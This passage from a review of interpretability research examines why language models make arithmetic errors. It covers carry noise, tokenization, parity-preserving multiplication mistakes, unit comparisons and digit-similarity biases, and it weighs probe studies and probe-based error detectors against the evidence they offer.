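P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Errors should be common when the carry potential is near a whole number and rare halfway between. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, and the formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate with σ at about 0.05. At that noise level, a carry potential of 1.97 gives an error 27% of the time, while one of 1.5 almost never does. The fitted σ rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. The fit covers only digits that were off by one, so it does not test how well carrying explains other errors.

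Probe results support this account. In a set of digits, half of which the model had got wrong, a probe read the column's sum correctly 89% of the time, choosing among 28 possible values. Even if the probe made no mistakes on the digits the model got right, it must have been correct for about 79% of those the model got wrong. Wen and colleagues also rebuilt the answer from two probes, one for the column's sum and one for the carry, and got 86.7% of digits right. Replacing the carry probe's output with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the sum probe's output with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%.

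Other models seem to make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that errors at what it calls close carries usually leave the answer only a few character edits from the correct one. For problems with exactly 15 close carries, it compared the number of carries a model got right before its first error with the number expected if each carry were a biased coin toss. The two matched well for some models, which suggests that their carry errors are independent.

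Carry errors are evidence that a model adds by columns, but a model could make them without a digit circle. The geometry in Qwen3-4B may even be evidence against one. In its last layer, Wen and colleagues found a continuous path between the states for neighbouring digits, except that 9 and 0 were far apart. On a digit circle, 9 and 0 would be as close as 4 and 5. But states this close to the output may mostly reflect the next token, so earlier layers could be arranged differently.

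#### Errors at token boundaries

The tokenizer also affects which digits go wrong. Singh and Strouse found that when digits were grouped from the right, 24 of 25 wrong sums contained an off-by-one error, nearly always in the last digit of an output token. The model apparently handled carries within a three-digit token better than carries between tokens. Such an error changes the answer by a power of 1,000. It looks digit-wise, but its position depends on where the tokens end.

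When grouping from the left misaligned the tokens, the fourth digit was often wrong, and by any amount, with off-by-one errors only slightly more common than others. Faulty carrying alone would not produce such a wide spread. In Llama 3's sums below 1,000, neither token boundaries nor misalignment can cause errors, so the main alternatives to misread digits are faulty carrying and an imprecise representation of size.

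### Multiplication errors that keep parity

Multiplication gives a more specific match between errors and periodic features. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, from single-digit factors up to three digits times four. They then checked whether wrong digits at least had the right parity. For any digit, four of the nine wrong alternatives share its parity, so guessing would preserve parity 44.4% of the time. These are the results for the tens digit:

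| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

When Qwen3.5-2B gets the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit usually has the same parity as the correct one. Noise on a plain digit circle would usually change the parity, because it would turn a digit into one of its neighbours. This suggests that the model encodes whether the tens digit is odd or even separately from the digit itself, and more reliably. A wave of period 20 could encode that parity, and Feucht and colleagues found neurons with that period in Llama 3.1 8B.

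The weaker effects in the other two Qwen models may have a simpler cause. If a model misreads the tens digit of one factor, the tens digit of the product shifts by that error times the other factor's units digit. A product of two digits is more often even than odd, and an even shift leaves the parity of the tens digit unchanged. If all wrong readings are equally likely, about two-thirds of the resulting wrong tens digits will have the right parity. That is close to the results for these two models, but misreading of this kind cannot explain the 92.7% result.

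Qwen3.5-2B preserved parity in 91% of its wrong hundreds digits on products of two three-digit numbers, though it got only 26.5% of the answers right. This weakens Bolton and colleagues' suggestion that Llama and Gemma may lack the effect because they are nearly guessing. Tokenization does not explain the difference, since Gemma also splits numbers into single digits, and Llama still showed no effect when spaces split its numbers the same way.

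The carry formula that worked for addition fitted these errors worse than a constant error rate. Off-by-one errors dominated only in the highest columns, where they made up 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands and 85% in the hundred-thousands. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were also close to the correct products, with a mean relative error of 1.1%. This is consistent with the digit-wise pattern, because a wrong tens digit changes a product by at most 90. None of these experiments used probes or interventions, so the parity feature is still only inferred from the model's answers.

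### Comparisons of two numbers

Comparing numbers avoids carrying altogether. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171:

| Digit that differs | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 259 of 4,491 | 6% |
| Tens | 140 of 4,491 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 356 of 4,410 | 8% |

If the model compared two noisy sizes, it should make many more errors on pairs such as 374 and 375 than on pairs such as 375 and 875. Instead, it made the most errors when the hundreds digit differed. This is good evidence against comparison by noisy size, but it doesn't show that the model compares digit by digit. A model that sometimes picks an answer by its position in the question would also make errors regardless of the numbers' sizes, and the published results don't separate the two orders in which a pair can appear.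 The prompt may matter too, since Cacioli found that the instruction-tuned version of the model compared plain numerals almost perfectly.

When quantities have units, accuracy depends much more on how close they are. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models compared pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when one quantity was much larger and fell sharply when the two were nearly equal. Both families showed this pattern despite their different tokenizers.

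A noisy sense of size could explain this, but the researchers found that two cruder cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, better predicted how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one quantity to the other. These cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger numeral but the metre is the larger unit. Among pairs that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the two cues together explained 76% of the variation in the model's preference, while the log of the ratio between the quantities, which determines the right answer, explained only 2%.

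Near-equal quantities are hard to compare partly because these cues tend to conflict when the quantities are close. A model could therefore make errors that look like noise in its representation of size even if it had encoded both numerals exactly. Changing the directions associated with the two cues also shifted the model's answers, which suggests that the model uses these cues.

#### Numbers that look alike

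Models also treat numbers as similar when their digits match. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. It compared the ratings with the difference between the numbers' logarithms and with their edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. For example, 100 and 200 have an edit distance of 1.

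| Wording of the question | Log distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| Marked as integers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| Marked as text strings | 41% | 31% | 62% |

The table shows the average share of variance explained. Adding edit distance to log distance raised this share by about 12 percentage points for plain numbers, and by about 8 even when the prompt marked them as integers. In base 4, edit distance explained more than log distance for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each decimal number in this range is a single token for the models, so they must have learned which numbers share digits.

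These ratings support a role for digits, though a person asked how similar 375 and 475 are might also notice the shared 75. The ratings provide no evidence of a circle, because edit distance treats every change of digit alike. On a digit circle, 375 should be more similar to 475 than to 875, although both are one edit away. Comparing the ratings for such pairs would test for a circle.

The researchers also designed a task in which matching digits leads to a wrong choice. The model had to choose which of two concentrations was closer to a target. For a target of 331, the options might be 231, which shares two digits with it, and 357, which is closer in value. The researchers report that the bias towards matching digits carried over into this task and led to wrong answers.

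### Errors on badly read inputs

If models use the structure a probe reads, they should make more errors on numbers the probe misreads. Kadlčík and colleagues checked how many wrong answers involved at least one input that their sinusoidal probe had misread:

| Model | Addition errors | Subtraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 39.1% | 9.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21.3% | 29.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 41.2% | 26.8% |
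| Llama 3 1B | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0% | 0.0% |

The high percentages for OLMo 2 may mean little, because the probe misread more numbers in these models. If it misread one number in ten, 19% of all problems would contain a misread input by chance. Kadlčík and colleagues do not report this base rate.

For Llama 3 1B, the probe misread four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999). Only 4 could occur in the addition problems, which used numbers from 1 to 499. If the test covered every possible pair, problems that included the number 4 made up 0.4% of the total but 4.6% of the errors. The model must then have got about 30% of those problems wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others.

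This striking association depends on a single number. The model may find small numbers harder in general, which could be checked by looking at its error rates on problems that add 3 or 5. The pattern doesn't appear in subtraction, where about 0.6% of problems contained 4, 977 or 999, and these accounted for only 0.4% of the errors. Poorly formed input vectors therefore explain few of Llama's mistakes overall, even though repairing them helped.

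Kadlčík and colleagues also found that the two smallest models assigned lower probability to their wrong answers than to their right ones, and that largely the same attention heads were active in both cases. They conclude that failures differ from successes in degree rather than in kind.

### Right answers that models do not give

Sometimes a probe finds the right result in a model that gives a wrong answer. *Language models learn universal representations of numbers* reports how often this happened in Llama 3.2 3B:

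| Operation | Model's answers right | Probe finds the result when the model is right | Probe finds the result when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 99.97% | 56.8% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 73.9% | 26.3% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.1% | 94.4% |

In these figures, the probe succeeds if it gives the right result at any layer, so it has 28 chances on each problem. The researchers report no chance rate for comparison, but random guesses among 1,000 numbers would succeed about 3% of the time. A real probe's guesses aren't random, and if they are usually close to the right result, one may match it exactly by luck. Counting how often the probe gives the right result plus one at any layer would measure this effect.

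In division, the probe did equally well whether the model was right or wrong. This fits the earlier suggestion that the model could often divide but gave its answer in an unexpected form. The multiplication result is more informative about real mistakes. There, the probe found the correct product in about three-quarters of the cases the model got right and one-quarter of those it got wrong.

#### Training the probe and prompting the model

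The gap that Yuchi and colleagues found on mixed notations was even larger, but their probe learned from 8,000 labelled problems, while each model saw one worked example. They also fine-tuned the models on the same problems:

| Model | Answers with one example | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
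| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

Most of the gap disappeared with equal training. The original models may have failed because one example was not enough to establish the task. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the answer in the example, and it switched position when Yuchi and colleagues reversed the example. Giving it several examples removed this bias.

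Adding the probe's training loss to fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did slightly worse. This suggests that clearer internal comparisons can help a model answer correctly. Yuchi and colleagues caution that they did not directly change the hidden states to test the effect on the answers.

#### Detecting errors with digit probes

Sun and colleagues detected errors in Gemma 2 2B by comparing two probes at the equals sign. One predicted the hundreds digit that the model was about to write, and the other predicted the correct digit. They treated disagreement between the probes as a sign of an error. They also trained a small network to predict directly whether the model would be right. Several of these detectors were over 90% accurate in the later layers, on a set with similar numbers of right and wrong answers.

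A probe might find the correct answer by reading the two inputs and adding them itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5, where other probes could already read the input digits. Probes for the correct answer did poorly there and succeeded only in later layers. The researchers conclude that the later layers probably contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines.

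Such a probe may only have to recognize that the model is about equally likely to output either of two digits, such as 3 or 4 in the hundreds place. It need not find a clean copy of the right answer. A similar probe by Wen and colleagues for Qwen3-4B was 82% accurate, and they interpret it as measuring how far a state lies from the boundary between two digits.

Detecting errors is also harder when they are rare. Gemma got only about 1% of these sums wrong, so a detector that was right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers would raise about five false alarms for every error it caught.

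Without further training, the detectors were about 85% accurate on word problems in which Gemma wrote each step as an equation. Asking Gemma to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11.8% of the errors the detectors had caught. For reasoning in ordinary prose, Sun and colleagues retrained the detectors on sums with longer numbers, and the best one was 72% accurate. The circular probe lost more accuracy than the others in this setting, reading the correct digit 49% of the time, compared with 69% for a small neural network. The two had performed about equally well on plain sums.
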